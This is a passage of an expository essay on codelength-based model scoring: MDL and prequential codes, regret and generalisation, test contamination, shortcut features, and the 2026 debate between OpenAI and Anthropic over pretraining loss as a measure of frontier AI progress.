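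GLM-4-9B gets the highest score because its tokens are long, even though it has the longest code per byte and uses the most computation per token. Subtracting 24 leaves a small numerator, so a slight change in S changes the score a lot. For Qwen3-8B, making tokens 3% longer at the same bits per byte would raise the score by 13%, while a 10% lower log loss would raise it by only 4%. Yuan and colleagues report correlations above 0.98 between Information Capacity and token size across their models.

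They count this as a feature, since a model with longer tokens needs fewer steps to read or write a given text. That's true, but the offset determines how much weight this advantage gets, and the offset has no meaning as a number of bits. Reporting bits per byte and operations per byte separately would be better for comparing predictions.

The penalty also ignores storage. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The two Llama 4 models have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, but both use 17 billion per token, so they receive the same penalty, and the larger one scores slightly higher. A penalty based on total size would be far greater for the larger model.

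The measure is useful for prediction within one model family. Yuan and colleagues could use the loss of a single Qwen3 model to estimate the losses of the others, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to within 3%.

### Contaminated and memorised text

A held-out loss is meant to be measured on text that is new to the model. If the training data included some of the test text, the model may have memorised parts of it, and Bob receives those parts with the weights, whose length the loss doesn't count. Suppose a model encodes new text at 0.70 bits per byte and memorised passages at 0.02. If memorised passages make up 5% of the test text, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.666, a bigger improvement than many real advances bring.

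Parameter Golf had a leak of this kind on its last day. According to the blog history, a widely copied script started the training data at document 10,000 instead of 50,000, so 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents were in the training set. The organisers disqualified the resulting scores of 1.047 and 1.043; the record without the leak was 1.0576. The advantage was small, presumably because a 16 MB model has little room to memorise anything, far less than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

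Evaluators usually guard against contamination by testing models on text they can't have seen. In September 2026, Magic compared its models with open ones on private code from Magic and other start-ups, and on recent research papers with few citations. It removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data or resembled that data too closely overall. It also extracted the test text with different software than it used for the training data, since a model can learn the quirks of one program's output. On the private code, Magic's largest model scored 0.194 bits per byte and the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.202.

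Magic could filter only its own training data. If the open models had trained on some of the papers, that would have helped them, so the lack of filtering for those models doesn't explain Magic's lead. With private text, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. A company's own code may also resemble the rest of its training data, even when no 96-character sequence matches.

Fresh text is no use for testing whether a model has learned established facts, because those facts should be in its training data. To test this, Magic had another language model reword or summarise the source documents, so that having memorised the exact wording would help less. Even after rewording, Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, predicted specific numbers and phrases from some of the original medical documents so well that Magic suspected it had memorised them.

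## Whether the shorter code belongs to the better predictor

A prequential codelength doesn't require clean test data, which are hard to find and easy to contaminate. It scores a learner on each training item before the learner trains on it. A learner that needs few examples to predict well gets a shorter code, while one that only memorises gains nothing, because the code already includes the labels it memorised. Grünwald adds that MDL protects against overfitting without a separate correction, and that one procedure can choose both the number of parameters and their values.

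These are good reasons to compute the score, but they don't guarantee that the model with the shorter code will predict better on future data.

### Two arguments from codelength to prediction

In a prequential code, if the data are in random order, the next item is a fresh draw from the source, so its expected codelength equals the current model's expected log loss on new data. The average codelength per item is therefore the average test loss along the learning curve. If more data don't make the learner worse, its final model should do at least as well as that average.

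For a two-part code, the link comes from counting. A code has few short codewords, so few classifiers can have short descriptions, and a bad one among so few is unlikely to fit the training data by luck. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, use a standard form of this argument, the Occam's razor bound. With probability 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

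true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where L is the length of its description in bits and m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true error rate of a classifier with a 1,000-bit description is at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error rate. For a 100,000-bit description the margin is 83 points, which is useless. A file of a neural network's weights is usually far longer than that, so researchers have looked for a smaller number that still measures what the network learned.

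### Regret as a bound on the trained parameters

Yang and colleagues propose the regret, which is the prequential codelength of the labels minus their codelength under the final network. Once Bob has decoded all the labels, he can train that network himself, so the message must somehow convey the network even though every bit encodes a label. Blier and Ollivier had left this argument informal and had not identified which description of the network the regret covers.

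Yang and colleagues' answer starts by keeping the training inputs fixed and imagining that the true source generates new labels for them again and again. Training on each set of labels gives a distribution T over final parameters, and T defines a code for those parameters. If training is deterministic, then

expected regret ≥ expected length of the parameters under T + KL(true label distribution ‖ prequential predictions).

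If training is random, Alice gets the bits behind its random choices back, as in the variational code, and the first term shrinks accordingly.

The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could by inferring them from T and the final parameters. Yang and colleagues call this condition interpolation-genericity. It fails when the network underfits, and also when the parameters practically identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly, because T has no formula for a real network.

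The condition is hard to meet when training is deterministic. If changing one label alters even one of a network's millions of weights, the weights identify the labels exactly, and the condition holds only when the training loss is zero. The first term may also be small. Only the labels vary in T, so if the photographs almost determine their labels, the parameters hardly vary and take few bits to specify. Most of the regret then comes from the second term, the bits lost while the learner was still predicting badly.

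Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on test errors from an earlier bound by Avrim Blum and John Langford. They take a fixed pool of m + n labelled examples and split it at random into m for training and n for testing. T depends on which inputs are in the training set, so their description includes the split as well as the parameters. Specifying one of C possible splits takes log₂ C bits, or about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

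The bits that name the split make the bound empty. The bound excludes a given number of test errors only if the probability of a split that hides them from the training set is below a certain threshold. Every split has probability 1/C, so no possible outcome is less likely than that, but naming the split pushes the threshold below 1/C. The bound therefore excludes nothing, and even with zero regret it allows the network to get every test example wrong. The version for random training has the same defect. Avoiding it would require a code for the parameters that doesn't depend on the split, and naming the split was meant to remove the need for such a code. The case for regret as a guide to generalisation therefore rests on the experiments.

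### Regret and the generalisation gap on CIFAR

Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths, three batch sizes, three strengths of weight decay, four seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. They computed each prequential codelength with up to 40 growing blocks, training the same network further on each block. They then compared the regret per image with the generalisation gap, measured both as test loss minus training loss and as training accuracy minus test accuracy. Following an earlier study, they counted only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

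Regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both versions of the gap. The best rival measure, which combines estimates of the information in the weights and in the internal activations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, and an estimate based on all the weights alone had 0.25 and 0.08. Regret's advantage was smaller in rank correlation. For the loss gap, its Spearman correlation was 0.88, against 0.85 for the best rival. Kendall's coefficient was 0.68, which means that ranking the networks by regret put about 84% of pairs in the right order.

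The CIFAR-100 experiment used all 50,000 training images and 99 networks that differed in depth, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The correlations again exceeded 0.9. The rival estimates didn't finish within 48 hours, so there is no comparison with them.

Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. Regret per image and the gap both subtract the final training loss from an average loss on unseen images, which are training images the network hasn't yet trained on for regret and test images for the gap. For about half the images in the prequential sum, the network has already trained on at least half the data, so that sum is close to a test loss. Yang and colleagues don't report a simple baseline, the loss on the last block minus the final training loss, which would have shown whether the rest of the learning curve adds anything.

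A small gap also doesn't guarantee good prediction. Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret and small gaps because heavy weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%. Anyone who picked the network with the lowest regret would have picked one of these. The total codelength doesn't have this flaw, since a network that predicts badly throughout has a long code. Both experiments used only residual networks trained on small photographs, so they didn't test language models or Transformers.

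### When every model is wrong

A worse problem with the two-part code is that MDL can keep choosing a bad classifier no matter how many examples it has, as Grünwald and Langford show with a constructed case.

Suppose one good classifier is wrong on 20% of new cases, and each of infinitely many bad ones is wrong on 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy cases, which make up 30% of the total, and guesses independently on each hard case with a 50% chance of being right. With 10,000 training cases, about 7,000 are hard, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^−7,000. But among the first 2^7,000 or so, one probably does. Identifying it takes about 7,000 bits, and the labels then need no more. The good classifier takes few bits to identify, but because of its 20% error rate the labels take about 7,220 bits. MDL therefore picks the bad classifier, which saves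 about 220 bits but predicts new cases much worse. With ten times as much data, both messages are ten times as long and the choice is the same. In this construction, the chosen classifier's error rate can exceed the good one's by nearly 16.1 percentage points.

The failure depends on misspecification. Grünwald and Langford turn classifiers into codes by assuming that each one errs at the same rate on all inputs, and no distribution of that form matches these data. If one did, Bayesian inference would converge on it. The failure also requires infinitely many classifiers and a code whose lengths grow slowly enough for Alice to specify classifiers very far down the list. MDL still fails in a variant where the good classifier is the best possible predictor and makes all its errors on hard cases, so uneven noise is enough to cause the failure. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their classifiers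 give only yes-or-no answers, while neural networks give graded probabilities, and they leave open whether the result extends to networks.

Two remedies favour the good classifier, but both use a score that is no longer the length of a message. The first is to minimise the Occam's razor bound, which is about 0.49 for the lucky classifier and 0.22 for the good one. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule approaches the lowest achievable error as data accumulate. The second is to lower the learning rate, which here means multiplying the bits for the data by a number below 1. At one half, the good classifier's 7,220 bits count as 3,610, while the lucky one's 7,000 are unchanged. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later proposed this second remedy for linear regression, where they had found a similar failure under uneven noise.

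Prequential scoring would also expose the lucky classifier, which gets 35% of the next cases wrong after getting every earlier case right. The full Bayesian mixture's yes-or-no decisions can be just as bad, even though its cumulative codelength never exceeds the good classifier's by more than a few bits. The mixture's probabilities still score well under log loss, so a short code does not guarantee a low error rate.

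### A bias between wrong and right models

Misspecification can also affect prequential code lengths. When Alice predicts with a single best-fitting parameter, the number of bits she needs to learn it depends on the ratio of the data's variance to the model's. As shown earlier, she needs more bits if the model's variance is too small. Grünwald and de Rooij point out that the ratio can also be below 1, in which case she needs fewer bits with the wrong model than she would with a correct one.

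Consider choosing between a Poisson and a geometric distribution for counts with a mean of 4. The Poisson then has variance 4 and the geometric has variance 20. Learning the mean from 1,000 Poisson counts takes about 5 bits with the Poisson code and 1 with the geometric code. For 1,000 geometric counts, it takes about 25 bits with the Poisson code and 5 with the geometric code. The geometric model therefore has an advantage of about 4 bits in the first case and 20 in the second. In Grünwald and de Rooij's experiments with these two families, selection by prequential codelength improved more slowly with extra data than selection by Bayesian or NML codes.

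The bias grows with the logarithm of the number of items, while a real difference in fit grows in proportion to the number of items. A few bits of bias can decide between two one-parameter models on a small sample, but they hardly matter between neural networks whose codes differ by thousands of bits. However, nobody has a formula for the corresponding bias in a network.

### The catch-up phenomenon

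A larger distortion arises when a complex model predicts poorly at first and well later. Suppose a simple model uses 0.5 bits per item throughout, while a complex one uses 0.9 for the first 10,000 items and 0.4 after that. The complex model's code is 4,000 bits longer after 10,000 items. It then saves 0.1 bits per item, so the two totals are equal only at item 50,000. During those 40,000 items, the model with the shorter total code is the worse predictor. Tim van Erven, Grünwald and Steven de Rooij described this catch-up phenomenon in 2007. A Bayesian mixture of the two models has the same problem, because it weights them by their totals so far.

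Letting the code change models partway solves this. Alice can use the simple model for the first 10,000 items and the complex one for the next 40,000, which takes 21,000 bits instead of the 25,000 that either model needs alone. Telling Bob when to switch adds about 18 bits. In practice, she can do this without knowing the best moment to switch, by mixing the predictions of all the models under a rule that assumes a small chance of switching at every step. The mixture then moves its weight to whichever model has recently predicted best.

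Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, applied this to pretrained vision networks. Such networks are usually tested with a small readout, or probe, but the result depends on the readout's size. Li and colleagues trained a linear readout and deeper ones with up to seven hidden layers, each with several training settings, and switched among all of them as the data arrived. On VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, plain Bayesian mixtures gave clearly longer codes than switching, which is evidence that the best readout changes with the amount of data.

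Linear or shallow readouts usually had the most weight on ordinary photographs, while deeper ones did on tasks such as judging distances or orientations. The best method sometimes changed only after a very large number of images. On ImageNet, adapting the whole pretrained network to the task gave better results only after about 800,000 images. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear readout of pretrained features after about 150,000.

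Li and colleagues prove that the extra codelength grows only logarithmically with the number of items. Their proof assumes simple statistical families with exact best-fit parameters, and they acknowledge that neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Switching also gives one codelength for the whole group of readouts, so an evaluator has to look at the weights at the end of the sequence to find out which readout is best at that point.

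### Whose code, and in what order

All these codelengths depend on choices made before the data arrive. Grünwald notes that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This constant matters little for an endless sequence, but for 500 measurements it may exceed the length of the whole message.

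*Minimum Description Length Model Selection* (de Rooij, 2008) argues that looking for short descriptions is a sensible strategy whatever the world is like, because we can hope to learn the truth from limited data only if it is simple or has a simple approximation. De Rooij prefers this to the common argument that the world is probably simple. De Rooij's argument justifies a preference for simplicity, but Alice still needs a way to choose the code she measures simplicity with.

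A prequential codelength depends on the choice of learner. The learner's architecture and settings act as a prior, and so does any pretraining, which the codelength does not count. Omitting pretraining is appropriate when the question is which learner to use, but misleading when someone attributes a short codelength to the architecture alone or treats it as a measure of the task's difficulty.

The order of the data also matters. Jorma Rissanen suggested using whichever order gives the shortest code, but a large dataset has too many orders to try. Li and colleagues found that different orders caused little trouble in their experiments. Order does have an effect, though, in sequences with a natural direction. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although in classical information theory the text contains the same information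 in either direction.

### Bits that no task needs

A codelength counts every bit equally, including bits that nobody cares to predict. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of random keys and file paths. Such files take many bits to encode but have little epiplexity, or learnable structure.

When we choose between models by codelength, pure noise is a smaller problem than structure that is learnable but useless. A thousand random 128-bit keys take at least 128,000 bits on average under any model, and that amount cancels when we subtract one codelength from another, though it makes the difference look small as a percentage. Useless structure that a model can learn doesn't cancel. If one model saves 5,000 bits by learning the layout of page headers and another saves 3,000 by learning arithmetic, the first has the shorter code, but the second is the better choice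 for someone who wants help with arithmetic.

Finzi and colleagues also report that presenting the same data in a harder order can raise the training loss yet improve performance on other tasks, because the model has to learn more structure to make its predictions. So the longer code sometimes belongs to the more useful model. But they propose epiplexity, their measure of how much structure a model has absorbed, mainly for choosing data rather than models, and they stress that it doesn't measure whether a given task needs that structure.

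### Shortcuts and changes in the data

A model can also get a short code by using a regularity that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a model and the bits the model saves on each label. In the invented example below, three models of the same images take 200, 2,000 and 12,000 bits to describe, and each label then takes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, respectively. The table gives the total number of bits.

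| Feature the model uses | 1,000 labels | 20,000 labels | 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (simple, unreliable) | 700 | 10,200 | 100,200 |
| Shape (reliable) | 2,200 | 6,000 | 42,000 |
| Watermark (complex, unreliable) | 12,100 | 14,000 | 32,000 |

The reliable model has the shortest total only between 6,000 and 100,000 labels. With fewer labels, the colour shortcut has the shortest total because its description is so short. With more, memorising the watermarks gives the shortest total.

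Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this pattern. The networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. Each image also had a colour that tended to go with the label, and a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns. To measure a feature's description length, they shuffled the other features, trained networks on the result and computed the regret. They also measured the bits per label on held-out images. From these two numbers they predicted how much data it would take for the shortest code to change from one feature to another.

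They then trained new networks on the intact images, using datasets of many sizes, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which shuffle reduced accuracy most. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the colours made the networks stop relying on them sooner, and enlarging the bank of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

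More data therefore helped at first, by making the code that relied on the colour shortcut too long, and later did harm, by making the watermarks worth learning. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes keep a model on the reliable feature. That would be risky in practice, since one would have to know which dataset sizes have this effect. Their images also contain neatly separable features, and the theory doesn't yet cover several features that each predict part of the label. The correlation also doesn't show that networks literally minimise a description length. The predictions come from how fast similar networks learn each feature alone, so the result may simply mean that, when features are mixed, a network first uses the ones it learns fastest in isolation.

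### Cross-validation and held-out log loss

An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the colour shortcut either, if its colours followed the same pattern. Held-out loss, cross-validation and codelength all measure how well a model predicts data like its training data. They differ in how much training the model has had when it makes the predictions.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Held-out log loss | How well does this finished model predict new data from the same source? |
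| Cross-validation | How well does this training method do with nearly all the data? |
| Prequential codelength | How many bits does this learner need in total, from its first item to its last? |
| Two-part codelength | Which model gives the shortest message if Alice has to send the model too? |

The prequential codelength is closely related to cross-validation. If Alice retrains after every item and averages her codelength over all possible orders, the bits for the 101st item are the average loss of a model trained on 100 random items and tested on another, which is a cross-validation score for a training set of 100. The prequential codelength adds up these scores for every training size from zero to n − 1, while leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the score for n − 1.

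In the catch-up example, the model with the shorter code is the worse predictor. After 30,000 items the simple model's code is 15,000 bits long and the complex model's is 17,000, but on new data the complex model uses 0.4 bits per item and the simple one uses 0.5. The complex model is therefore the better choice for deployment now, while the simple one is the better choice of learner for many small datasets, even though it would predict less well on a large test set.

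The two rankings usually differ less for real networks. Li and colleagues ranked 12 pretrained vision networks by codelength and by the accuracy of the best readout with hidden layers. The same four networks ranked highest by both measures. The largest Transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images ranked first by accuracy but third by codelength, because codelength also counts its results with little data. The differences among the top four were not statistically significant across the 19 tasks.

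The choice of measure may depend on the available compute and the kind of data. Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten networks on 90% of the data each, which takes about nine times the computation of a single run, while a prequential code with doubling blocks takes about as much as one run. For data that arrive over time, ordinary cross-validation lets a model train on data later than its test data, which a prequential code avoids by encoding the data in chronological order. If clean data are plentiful and only the finished model matters, held-out log loss is the simplest and most direct measure.

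An evaluator needs data from a different source to test how well a model performs on it. Li and colleagues found that in a few VTAB tasks the test images differed systematically from the training images. They pooled and reshuffled the two sets, which made the comparison fair but meant it could no longer show which networks performed best despite the difference.

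## Pretraining loss as a yardstick for frontier language models

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using codelength to compare the most capable AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well the company's language models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict one fixed dataset. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. If so, measuring progress in compression is a good way to follow progress in AI.

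He proposes measuring models by pretraining loss, the average log loss of a base model. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Critics responded within days, and the argument soon mixed three disputes, over whether a lower loss means a more capable base model, whether it means a more capable finished system, and whether the measure would stay reliable if companies could gain by distorting it.

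### OpenAI's figures

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same held-out data from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

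These seemingly small differences apply to every token. The geometric mean of the probability a model gives to the correct next token is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.761.

OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels only after the models existed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a collection of reactions on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, includes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 extends a pattern that no theory explains, though it may turn out right.

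### Units, tokenizers and a small dataset

Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures to be in nats. On that reading, GPT-4's loss was 1.31 bits per token and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 1.10. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 215,000 fewer bits to encode with the newer model.

Nats per token are comparable only between models that use the same tokens, so evaluators usually convert to bits per byte. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the plot may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model that needed as many bits per byte as GPT-4 would have had a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden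 some of GPT-4o's progress, but it can't explain why losses fell in 2026 unless OpenAI has since gone back to shorter tokens.

OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of data. This affects comparisons between models less than it affects each model's measured loss, because every model predicts the same code and much of the sampling error cancels. Suppose two models' losses typically differ by 0.5 nats on any one token, in either direction. With 100,000 independent tokens, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.0016. That is too large to distinguish a loss of 0.904 from 0.902, but small enough to easily distinguish 0.91 from 0.76. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true error would be larger.

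I would worry more about the data being narrow than about it being small.

The code all comes from one company, so a model that was trained on more code in the same style gains an advantage that may not carry over to other text. Ivanov, a researcher whose own estimate appears below, cites a related criticism that developers now train their models on more code, which would lower this loss faster than others.

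### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

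The obvious explanation for the curve's shape is that OpenAI got better at pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes Ord's explanation as doubtful but possible.

OpenAI's choice of which models to build also affects the shape of the trend. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. A line through all the models therefore shows slow progress in years when OpenAI was mostly releasing models with higher losses than it could already achieve. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

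METR found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) similar in size to the apparent acceleration in loss, although one might expect ability to have accelerated too if the change in loss is real. The ECI is the usual yardstick for ability, and the research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that gives a possible reason for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model can write thousands of tokens while it works on a benchmark problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

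A change in the source of progress could also explain the mismatch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, but the ECI rose from 126 to 153, so other parts of development must have produced nearly all of that gain. If progress in pretraining sped up in 2026 while progress in those other parts slowed, overall progress could have continued at a similar rate.

### Anthropic's curve

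Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Pachocki had also suggested that companies use loss, together with other measurements, to set limits on development. Kaplan sees three drawbacks to this: loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, companies can easily make their loss look worse, and a limit on loss would push them to use more reinforcement learning.

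Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The losses therefore don't show that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT. Units alone can make a difference this large. If GPT-4's tokens averaged four bytes on OpenAI's code, its 0.91 nats per token would equal 0.33 bits per byte. Expressing each curve as a percentage of its starting value would remove the units, but the difference in data would remain.

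机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. According to the values in its report, loss fell by 0.063 from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year, to reach 0.225 with an unreleased internal model in November. Anthropic's rate therefore roughly doubled, compared with OpenAI's sevenfold increase. This weakens the idea that all leading companies' pretraining suddenly sped up together, although different endpoints would give different rates.

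Both companies' figures support loss over training computation, another common yardstick. Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for so much of the progress that total computation is a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than loss is. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

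### Loss and the ability of base models

There is good evidence that base models with lower losses are more capable. In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly as the models compressed text better. The relationship can't stay linear indefinitely, since benchmark scores stop at 100%, and most smooth relationships look linear over a short range.

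In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned model can do without writing out its reasoning. One would expect loss to work best as a yardstick here, because a model that has to answer immediately can't make up for weak predictions by working through the problem in writing.

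Loss can correlate strongly with a benchmark score without being the best way to forecast it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark results directly from the training budget in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, and this direct method extrapolated better than forecasting from loss.

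One reason for the difficulty is that a test score depends on details that an average over text leaves out. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Its average loss on ordinary text doesn't show how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, so two base models can have the same loss and different scores.

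### What reinforcement learning adds

The table shows the main comparison in Anthropic's reply. The losses and Anthropic's scores are from 机器之心, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same figures up to rounding. Anthropic calculates its scores with an internal version of the ECI. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

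| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but the public scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

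Loss correctly ranks GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before answering). It does not rank models correctly when the comparison also includes reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the gap. In an analysis of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes over the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, their models began to produce reasoning tokens, and they spent more computation on each answer. Progress sped up around that time on three of the analysis's four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

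Pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, whereas a reasoning model first writes its own text and then uses it to answer. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Measuring the loss after reinforcement learning wouldn't help either, since post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting plain text.

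When models have gone through similar later training, their losses may still be informative. 机器之心 reports both numbers for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them internal. They range from Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to the November internal model, with 0.225 and 186.3. The correlation is −0.95, and each reduction of 0.01 in loss goes with about 5.6 more points. But nearly everything at Anthropic probably improved over those months, so time alone could produce much of this correlation. The pattern also has an exception, since an internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scores 1.6 points less.

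### How much ability grows at a fixed loss

These examples show that ability can change while loss stays the same, but not how fast this usually happens. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the rate from open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used every such model with a published ECI score and an available base model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The 19 models he used date from January 2025 to July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

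He measured the base models on three collections of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous data. All of it was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the perplexities for the different tokenizers. He then fitted

ECI score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ability at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

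The formula, which uses loss and date, accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. This is some evidence against the worry about OpenAI's choice of data, although the code he used didn't come from a single company's codebase.

Loss and release date are hard to separate because newer models tend to have better base models. With only nineteen models, there are few cases where one changed without the other, which is partly why the interval is so wide. The coefficient also combines every improvement that doesn't show up in the loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Restricting the data to one company's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

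Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude. The rate may have been higher at OpenAI. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the ECI rose by 27 points, or about 10 points a year, with little change in loss. That period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which may have caused a one-time jump.

If the estimate applies, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most about half. The actual effect could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into everything else, an incentive nobody had during the period Ivanov's data cover.

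### Loss as a target

Luck can't make a codelength much shorter, but anyone can make one longer. Companies competing for the lowest loss therefore have to improve their models or leak the test data into training. Under a limit on how low the loss can be, a company would benefit from reporting a high loss, which takes no skill.

In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. An auditor could repair this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution that has a weight of 0.1%. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and one token in a thousand contains a Z, each Z token then takes at most 28 bits, and the average loss rises by only about 0.03 bits per token. An auditor can also correct a badly set temperature.

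Kaplan's examples are harder to undo. According to 机器之心, they include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives to the loss, and training models that don't predict the next token, such as text diffusion models. A company could also leave the test data in a format that its model isn't used to. A company could do any of this without intending to cheat, and the model could be just as strong after reinforcement learning.

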